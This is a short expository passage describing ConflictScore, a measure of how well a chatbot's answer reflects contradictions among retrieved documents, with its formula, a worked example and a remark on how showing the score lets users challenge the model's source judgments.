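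A model could also show users the disagreement instead of resolving it. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure how well an answer reflects conflicts between documents. They break the answer into single claims and check each claim against every document separately. For one claim, the share of relevant documents that contradict it is

conflict = contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

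If nine documents support a claim and one contradicts it, the conflict score is 0.1. The score counts every document equally, so fifty copies of a false story would count fifty times. A chatbot that reported the score would still need judgment about which documents were independent and which deserved trust. But users could see the documents and challenge that judgment, which they can't do with a weight applied during training.
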